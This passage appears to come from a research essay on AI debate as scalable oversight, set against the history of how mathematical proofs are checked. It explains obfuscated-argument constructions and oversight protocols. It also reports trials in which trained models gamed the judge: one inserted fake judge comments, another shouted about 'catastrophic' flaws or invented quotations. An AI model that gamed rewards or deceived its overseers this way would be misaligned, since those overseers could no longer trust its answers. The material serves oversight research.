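The gap is in that last step, which assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. Cauchy's theorem on infinite sums failed because of a similar assumption about limits. Here the assumption is correct, because xᵏ approaches 1/x uniformly between any two positive numbers.

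About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection other mathematicians had raised, most did not change their minds. They apparently thought the author was entitled to leave the step out. The disagreement was therefore about how much a proof has to justify.

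This was a single proof, chosen to be debatable, so we cannot infer that three-quarters of mathematicians would reject a typical textbook argument. But the disagreement is a problem for a protocol that relies on the judge to check one small step, because a judge who accepted this step and one who rejected it would reward different debaters, even if both understood it perfectly.

Referees do not necessarily check every step either. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics*, surveyed journal editors and found that they did not all expect referees to verify proofs in full. Once a paper is in print, readers are even less likely to do so. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, who said they commonly read published proofs for ideas rather than to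 check them, and that they take the reputations of the author and the journal into account. These are reports of what people think they do, but they help explain how the errors in Bergman's reviews got past referees and why so few other readers pointed them out.

### When one correct person convinces a group

Experiments on group reasoning give more encouraging results. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, had students solve mathematics problems alone and then in groups. Of the rules they compared, "truth wins" best predicted the groups' answers. Under this rule, a group adopts the right answer if at least one member has it.

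This rule is very different from voting. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one person with the right answer, but only a 16% chance of having a correct majority.

Laughlin and Ellis expected the correct answer to prevail in a group only on demonstrable problems, which they defined by four conditions. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right solution. The member who is right needs enough ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

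In a debate, the judge has to meet the third condition. They must be able to tell a correct demonstration from an incorrect one, even if they could not find the answer themselves. In the disputes over Euler's formula and Mochizuki's proof, people also disagreed about definitions or what counted as an adequate explanation, so even the first condition was in doubt.

A confident speaker might produce the same result without a good argument. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this possibility with puzzles such as this one. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

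The answer is yes whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at Patrick. If she is not, Paul is a married person looking at her. Many people answer that we cannot tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

In the first two experiments, participants answered alone and then read an argument against their answer that gave no sign of its author's confidence. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. In two more experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, participants discussed problems in groups. The person with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind alone, which suggests they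 had understood the argument and not just copied the answer.

These are good results for the last step of a debate. If two debaters have narrowed their disagreement to something as short as the puzzle about Linda, an ordinary judge can probably recognise the right argument. The experiments don't show whether debaters could narrow a disagreement that far. The problems in the experiments were short enough for everyone to consider the whole argument at once, and either somebody already knew the answer or the researchers supplied it. In a long proof, someone first has to find the faulty step. A judge who checked the whole proof instead would also make mistakes. Someone who assesses each step correctly 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

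The students also had no reward for defending a wrong answer, and the arguments for wrong answers to such puzzles are usually poor. Participants' low rate of switching to wrong answers is therefore little evidence of how they would cope with a trained dishonest debater.

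## Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

A judge who recognises every error they are shown can still reach the wrong verdict if neither debater can find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their experiments could often build arguments with errors that neither side could find. The researchers had already changed the debate rules to stop evasive answers, ambiguous claims and several other tricks, but they had no fix for these arguments.

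### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. She and Bob both know that her answer is wrong, but neither can tell which step is false. Bob can do no better than challenge a step at random, so he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and sides with Alice.

Now suppose Alice's answer and all 100 steps are true, but Bob dishonestly insists that one of the steps is wrong. The judge again sees a long argument, a critic who cannot name the flaw, and a checked step that turns out to be true. If the judge started with a 50% suspicion that the argument was flawed, finding one step true lowers it to 49.7%, and finding ten true lowers it to 47.4%. The false argument nearly always wins if the judge accepts any argument that nobody can fault, but the true one always loses if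 the judge rejects any argument that a critic doubts.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example of an obfuscated argument uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. These ranges are enough because a number that isn't prime has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root. Bob can quickly find that 7 is a factor. For RSA-2048, he would have more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates to check. If he always knew which range to challenge as Alice split them into smaller ones, he could work out the factors.

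This example would probably not fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by arguments about physics puzzles, such as the one about the iceberg. They saw no easy way to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments without checking every statement, and the honest arguments were long too. Two honest arguments already had about 30 statements each when they were less than half worked out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favour the honest side.

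They also give a recipe for such arguments. Let F be the false statement that Alice wants to defend. She picks a statement A that she thinks has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Because F is false, "if A, then F" is false when A is true and true when A is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false.

Alice then defends each claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks another even-chance statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and she knows no better than Bob which one is false.

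One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may have only a feeling, from long practice, that an approach makes a problem messy, and a newcomer has no way to check that feeling.

Barnes and Christiano cite incorrect proofs that mathematicians believed for years as evidence that flawed arguments can look sound. Those proofs are a weaker form of the problem, because most of their readers had no reason to doubt the conclusion. Voevodsky's 1991 theorem is the closest match, since its critics had a counterexample for years before anyone could identify the false step.

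### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step before Bob picks the one for the judge to check. It is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 explanation by the protocol's designers, covers steps that depend on human judgement, where Alice predicts what the judge would say.

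Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. If there are 300 studies, Alice predicts the judgement for each one, Bob names one prediction he disputes, and a person reads only that study.

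Alice cannot hide a flaw here, because Bob can redo each step and compare his results with hers. This takes him only slightly more work than the original computation, even if a dishonest Alice has done far more. Where people's judgements vary, Alice instead predicts a probability, which the judge tests by answering the disputed question several times.

The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that people cannot follow. If it answers a question in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person, Alice would have to write out a million steps.

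Alice could save work by writing out only her own 1,000 steps and expanding the one Bob disputes, which makes 2,000 steps in all. But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Alice can include steps whose answers neither debater knows, and get exactly one wrong. Bob then has to choose a step before seeing any expansions, and he would have to expand every step to be sure of finding the error.

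The designers considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. In the prime-number example, he could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask her to factor the product. They report that this works for some problems but not others.

Barnes and Christiano had already noted that debaters who can write out a whole argument may not need a debate, since a program could check every step, as Lean does with a formal proof. Doubly-efficient debate still has an advantage when people must do the checking, as in the caffeine review, because it takes little of their time.

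### How prover-estimator debate works

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a protocol with a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. Bob only has to estimate how likely the flaw is to be in each part of the argument, without having to find it.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her answer is right.
2. Alice splits her answer into a few subclaims that support it.
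3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

After each split, the judge compares Bob's probability for the claim with the probability that his estimates for the subclaims imply. Alice wins points from Bob if the two differ in the direction she predicted, and loses points to him if they differ in the other direction. At the end, the judge checks the last claim directly and scores Bob's estimate for it in the same way.

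Suppose Alice says that a town's library opened before 1900. She offers three subclaims: an 1897 newspaper reports the opening, the council's accounts for 1898 include a librarian's wages, and a photograph from 1899 shows people borrowing books. Her answer stands if at least two are true. All three are true, but the judge has time to check only one.

The stakes are 1 point for Bob's first estimate, 1.5 for the comparison and 2.25 for the final check. Alice's average score depends on what Bob does:

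| | Bob is honest | Bob lies at first, then tells the truth | Bob lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's estimate for the answer | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| His estimate for each subclaim | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| What those estimates imply for the answer | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Alice's points from the first estimate | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Points from the comparison | 0 | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Points from the final check | 0 | 0 | 2.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 |
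| Alice's total | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the last column, Bob keeps his estimates consistent by giving each pair of subclaims a 20% chance of being false together. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so his estimates give it a 40% chance of being false and the answer a 60% chance of failing. The judge then looks up one record, finds it genuine and penalizes Bob for his 60%. Alice's points are subtracted from Bob's score, so he does best by telling the truth.

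The same scoring deals with the 100-step argument that contains one hidden flaw. Bob gives the answer a probability of 0% and each step 99%. If Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she is right 99 times in 100 and wins 0.01 of the stake each time. Once in a hundred times she picks the false step and loses 0.99 of it. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The hidden flaw earns her nothing, although Bob never finds it.

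### What the theorem guarantees

The protocol's main theorem has two parts. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice with a stable argument who knows the right answer to every subclaim can earn at least a fixed average score no matter what Bob does, even if he has far more computing power. In the library example, that score is 1 point.

Soundness limits how much Alice can score by giving wrong answers. For any strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that needs only moderately more computing than hers and limits her average score to about the share of questions she gets right. With the stakes in the library example, if Alice is right 70% of the time, she averages at most slightly more than 0.7 points against that reply.

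These are averages over many questions, so the theorem does not establish who is right in any one debate. The protocol is for training AI systems and could not have settled an individual dispute such as the one over Mochizuki's proof.

The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into a few parts at a time. The theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs one by correcting his estimates against the true answers wherever Alice could have noticed a difference. Nobody can run that procedure on questions whose answers are unknown, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

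A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the debaters must have access to the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to hide flaws that Bob cannot account for.

### Correct arguments that are too delicate

Completeness depends on stability, which measures how errors in the subclaims add up. Suppose Bob's estimates make each subclaim wrong with a probability of at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are arranged,

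probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The library argument has ρ = 1.5, because the conclusion fails only if two records fail together. If Alice needed all three records, ρ would be 3, since any single failure would defeat the conclusion. An argument with n essential steps has ρ = n.

The stakes must rise by a factor of ρ each round, or Bob can gain by lying. Suppose Alice needs all three records but the stakes stay at 1, 1.5 and 2.25. Bob assigns a probability of 40% to her true answer and 80% to each record, as if there were a 60% chance that exactly one record was false. His estimates are consistent, so the comparison earns Alice nothing. The final check shows that he was off by only 20 percentage points, which is worth 2.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. Her total is 0.85 instead of 1, so Bob has gained by lying.

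Higher stakes would correct this but make the results much noisier. With 100 essential steps, Bob can give a true answer 0% and each step 99%, the same estimates he would honestly give if the argument had one hidden flaw. The final check has to be worth at least 100 points to make up for the point Alice loses at the start. She then wins 1 point every time if the argument is sound. If it has a hidden flaw, she wins 1 point in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 99 points in the other. The two cases differ only in that rare debate, as they did when Bob challenged steps at random.

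Splitting the argument in stages does not help. If Alice divides each claim into two essential halves, the possible error doubles every round and is 128 times as large after seven rounds.

The prover-estimator protocol will usually fail to reward a correct argument that depends on every one of its many steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. However, an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument can't rely on being rewarded for it either.

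Proofs are the clearest example of delicate arguments. If every page of the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups contained one essential claim, the possible error would grow by a factor of 15,000. But mathematicians' confidence in a theorem often rests on more than one proof. The four-colour theorem, for example, turned out to be true even though Kempe's proof failed. A debate about whether a theorem is true, unlike one about whether a particular proof is valid, could therefore use several lines of evidence, such as a proof, a second proof by other means, and a long search that found no counterexample.

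Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever the simple claims at the bottom of the argument have enough independent evidence. They use a majority-voting method that goes back to John von Neumann. They also ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. The history of Grunwald's theorem suggests that this is hard, because the theorem had two published proofs and was false.

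A protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use Bob's estimates for the rest. This would suit a question whose mathematical parts are exact and whose other parts rest on plentiful evidence. It would not help with a long chain of essential steps that nobody can formalise.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post soon after it appeared. She was impressed by the technical work, but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which implied that the protocol avoids obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

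Her original question was how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from an obfuscated one. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then it ignores the honest ones too. She later commented that she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

She saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. If obfuscated arguments are not rare, debate would need a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, mathematicians can quickly judge the lemmas behind a primality test, but they have no similar intuition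 about which range contains a factor.

Irving answered her first comment with "I agree with this!" and said that he hoped for more experiments with people and for test questions designed to reveal obfuscation. In another reply he added that a stable argument is useful only if Alice also knows that its parts are true. One can always rewrite a problem algebraically so that a great deal of independent evidence supports the answer, but Alice would then face subclaims that she could not answer.

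Barnes is right about the original examples. With 100 essential steps, Bob's honest estimates for a flawed argument are identical to his dishonest estimates for a sound one, so the protocol cannot reliably reward the sound argument. It does, however, remove the reward for obfuscation without requiring Bob to do the impossible.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. Models with one to eight billion parameters answered questions about long passages, and larger models acted as the judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the answer, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50%.

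Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and the way models learn, not merely from the size of the models. Their evidence is thin because the models were very small, the debates were shallow, the judge's answers were noisy, and no question was designed to contain a hidden flaw. They acknowledge that the results do not refute the protocol.

### An error in the main theorem

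The theorem about prover-estimator debate is also one of the flawed results in this history. The June 2025 version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found the error, repaired the theorem and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The definition and stakes used above come from that later version.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 example shows how much depends on the definition of stability. They describe a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. For an argument like the one about the library, which needs two subclaims out of three, confidence in the main claim is 97.2% if the subclaims fail independently, 90% if one mistake would spoil all three, and 85% if they fail in pairs, as in Bob's story. The 2026 definition covers every such arrangement, so it must allow errors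 to grow from one round to the next, and the stakes grow at the same rate.

Lakatos would have called this repair lemma-incorporation. It kept the protocol's main idea but changed the condition under which the theorem holds, much as mathematicians repaired Cauchy's theorem on infinite sums by requiring uniform convergence.

The error stood for at most 13 months. In the online discussion of the 2025 post, several people asked how strong the stability condition was and how often real arguments would meet it, but nobody asked whether the theorem followed from it. These readers wanted to know whether the protocol would be useful, so their silence about the proof is only weak evidence that the error was hard to find. The work also seems to have involved Lean, which the new version's acknowledgements thank for refusing to accept one author's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs.

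The original authors kept a theorem and their critics received credit for the repair, so both sides gained from the correction. The rules of a debate protocol would not have allowed both to gain.

### Protocols without an honest debater

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which must argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) instead use a single AI prover, which answers questions from a much weaker verifier and is not assumed to be honest.

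Complexity theorists have long known that one prover can convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 debate proposal reached. But the method rewrites the whole computation as algebra, so the verifier has to know how every step works. Nobody can rewrite a step such as "a person judges that this study has a clear flaw" this way. Theorists model such a step as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. Unlike the single-prover result, the 2018 debate result relativizes, meaning that it still holds whatever the black box contains.

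No relativizing protocol with a single prover can work efficiently for every computation. Suppose a million people each answer yes or no, and the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd. One false report reverses the result, so the verifier would have to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If a result can survive errors in 5% of the answers, the prover must falsify more than 5% of them to pass off a false result. A verifier who checks 90 answers at random then has about a 99% chance of catching at least one false answer, however many answers there are in total.

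When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could change its earlier answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues make the prover send a short checksum for each layer of answers at the start, which ties it closely enough to one set of answers. They also have a protocol for oracles with a simple algebraic form, which can represent a database. This protocol needs only one oracle query, but its guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power.

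They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest that taking the majority answer from several people could make many tasks robust. This would not work for one of their examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct.

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and three people judge each one. Changing two of the 3,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the whole contract. A verifier who checked half the answers at random would have only a 75% chance of finding at least one of the two, and reading every passage once would have been less work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by putting a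 few key phrases into laws he drafted. Similarly, one wrong step can invalidate a proof in which every step is essential.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduces the work of checking by rewinding the prover, which is possible with an AI system but not with a person. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. The restored prover has no record of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit.

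The prover first computes a complete record of the computation, including the answers it claims the oracle gave, and encodes it with enough redundancy that the verifier can recover any part from a few entries. The prover keeps the record, and the verifier asks for one entry at a time, rewinding the prover after each. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the prover is in effect answering from a record fixed in advance. The verifier then asks the real oracle a random sample of the recorded questions and compares its answers with those in the record. Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination works on the same principle.

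Guan and colleagues tested the method with a judge modelled on the one in the 2018 image-classification game, which sees only six pixels of a picture. In computations that used up to 67 million of the judge's judgements, the verifier typically needed about 76 of them to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. Checking 76 at random is enough only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the judgements to be wrong, so the computations in the test were very robust. Verification took less work than repeating the whole computation only when there were more than about seven million judgements.

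Unlike Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations, the method does not depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and it works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the verifier must control all of the prover's memory, because the guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere the verifier does not rewind.

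## Trials of debate with people and AI models

Researchers have tried debate on handwritten digits, science fiction stories, physics puzzles, computer code and competition mathematics, and it often helped the judge. But in many of these trials the debaters had information that the judge could not see, so a single quotation could settle a dispute. By contrast, a referee who reads a proof already has all the information and may still miss the false step.

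### Debaters with hidden information

In one game from the 2018 proposal, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and named different digits, one of which was right. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit to the judge, up to six in total. The judge was a third program that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them.

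Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. That fell to 74.4% when its opponent did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Jonquières had similar freedom when he kept changing his definition of a polyhedron.

Most of the successful lies were claims that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would need to point to an empty place where an 8 has a line. The rules let debaters point only to pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not use the best counterexample.

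Later trials replaced the pictures with stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. Two debaters read a story of about 27,700 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could end the debate at any time and lost a little of their score for each extra round. In other sessions the judge heard a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

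*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with AI models as the debaters. It compares judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help.

| Trial | Debaters | Judge | Right answers with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 digit game | Programs | Program | 88.9% | 59.4% with random pixels |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
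| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Weaker AI models | 76% | 48% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 88% | 60% with no help |

The last two gains look larger partly because they are measured against judges with no help, who know nothing about the story and are easier to beat. Even a dishonest adviser has to quote some of the story to the judge.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, even though the text was short and the debater was motivated to find it. In another 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early. With a single adviser, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. More skilful debaters should overlook fewer important points, while a more skilful adviser would hide more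 evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

The trials that Barnes and Christiano ran with colleagues at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 are closer to a dispute about a proof. The debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. The judge could read the whole question and lacked only the ability to answer it.

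Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. No result in the table meets that standard. Their first debates, in free text, were far from reliable, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The honest debater also did worse when the opponent's framing of the problem dominated the debate.

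Stricter rules prevented much of the evasion, but Barnes, playing both debaters, then accidentally produced an argument whose flaw neither side could find. The puzzle was whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. She could not find the mistake, though she was fairly sure there was one because, without friction, a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible.

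Barnes was in a position like Simpson's in 1998, when he had a good reason to reject a theorem but could not say which step of its proof failed. She knew everything her opponent knew, so her opponent was not hiding the flaw from her. A judge might have accepted the perpetual motion argument, but the researchers wanted verdicts to depend on one small claim because comparing two large arguments is harder on harder subjects.

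By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The result is a strong warning, but it comes from a small group who were looking for weaknesses, and it does not measure how often a critic new to the arguments would miss the flaws.

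AI debaters have also had less success when the judge has the same information as they do. Michael (2024) said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that Google DeepMind had not got positive results on tasks such as science exam questions, where there was no hidden text to quote. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by the DeepMind researchers Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), describes those 2024 findings as mixed.

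Debate did help human judges in a trial about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they followed a debate between AI models, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single AI adviser. After the debate, they were still wrong on about three claims in ten. The judges included people with mainstream views and people sceptical of them, so the result is some evidence against the worry that judges will just keep their existing beliefs.

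### Critics of code and mathematics

In 2026 researchers began testing debate on problems where an AI model writes its own solution and another model criticises it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming tasks, logic puzzles and olympiad-style mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they had the judge hear only from the model that wrote the solution.

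Debate clearly helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects tested. The judge's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles with two pairs of models, by 7.6 points on code with one pair, and by 5.0 and 2.5 points on mathematics. In the other three combinations, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The weakest judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

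The improvement came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. But the judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. One judge's score for correct decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that their judges were mostly uncritically accepting a better-informed model's opinion, despite instructions to check it.

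One reader objected that because the critic is free to agree, the protocol is a method of grading rather than a contest. The researchers accepted this. Their trial is good evidence that a second opinion helps, but it can't show how judges cope with a critic who gains from misleading them.

### Using debate in training

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems by having them debate, but the trials above mostly tested whether debate helped the judge. An early attempt at such training in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did improve it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again using stories that the judge had not read.

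Kenton and colleagues moved to competition mathematics, where the judge could read everything the debaters could. One Gemini model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. The judge never saw the right answers, so the researchers could use them to measure the effect of the training.

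| Method of training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge rewards Alice, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge rewards Alice after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| A program rewards Alice by comparing her answer with the right one | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the first and last methods. More importantly, the improvement lasted. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not learn these tricks when Bob took part in the debate.

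Bob also learned tricks. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms until he won nearly every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed, so the researchers had to limit his criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe him writing in capitals and demanding that the judge recognise a "catastrophic" flaw. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because his reward depended on Alice losing.

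Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate this to some extent because they keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard Bob. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. But the word limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake, and they don't yet have a better way to control him.

To avoid the cost of training, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many attempts and selected those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 problems, AI models wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each criticism. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate, but adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference.

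That last result is awkward for debate, which relies on each side getting better at beating the other. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit. Its critic also could not learn new criticisms, because it selected from a fixed set.

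Guan and Hou could not get small models to learn prover-estimator debate, despite the protocol's theoretical guarantees. The Gemini experiment succeeded, but it used a simpler protocol and far more capable models, so it leaves open whether prover-estimator debate needs larger models or a different training method.

### Located errors and general doubts

In the history of mathematics, critics who could point to a false step usually settled disputes much faster than those who could only show that something was wrong. Kempe conceded when he saw Heawood's map, but Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept Simpson's counterexample. The debate trials provide some support for this pattern.

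In the Gemini experiment, Bob persuaded the judge by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example asking whether the numbers should be real or complex, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Elasky and colleagues likewise report that useful critics gave the judge something concrete, such as an inconsistency in a puzzle's grid or a test case that made a program fail.

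A false criticism can be as specific as a true one, so pointing to a particular place in a solution helps only if the judge checks it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. The judge could have compared the quotations with Alice's solution, but it often believed Bob.

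False claims of flaws can also make a judge doubt a real one. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning, so critics searched for mistakes in front of the judge. They often announced several flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one, by which point the judge was suspicious of everything they said.

Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge of the truth is more worrying. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train him. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. It was evidently harder to convince than the groups in which one person with the right answer to a short puzzle could persuade the rest.

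None of these trials directly compared objections that name the false step in a proof with objections that give a good reason to think some step must be false. Researchers could test this by showing judges the same faulty proof with each kind of objection. The evidence so far comes from reading transcripts, and it compares real gaps with quibbles and made-up flaws.

The mathematical trials also rewarded correct answers instead of correct proofs. If Alice reached the right answer through a false step, the judge was supposed to rule for her even after Bob found the error. Under the same rule, Heawood would have lost a debate over whether four colours are enough. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who notices a flaw in Alice's reasoning must then work out the answer independently, which is much harder than recognising the flaw.

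AI systems can find false steps in published proofs and construct counterexamples to them, as Axiom's agents did with Walter's 1986 paper. But Lean checked that work, and nobody was defending Walter's step. The debate trials described here did not measure how often a model can construct a counterexample to a faulty proof, or whether a weak judge would understand one while an opponent tried to explain it away.

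### Longer arguments

Several trials varied the number of rounds, with inconsistent results. Elasky and colleagues found that replies after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the Gemini experiment, a reply from Alice helped only when the judge was weak, but it then made up for most of that weakness. Arcadia Alignment found that a reply improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on proofs written in Lean. On the Lean problems, letting the solver think longer worked better than adding a debate.

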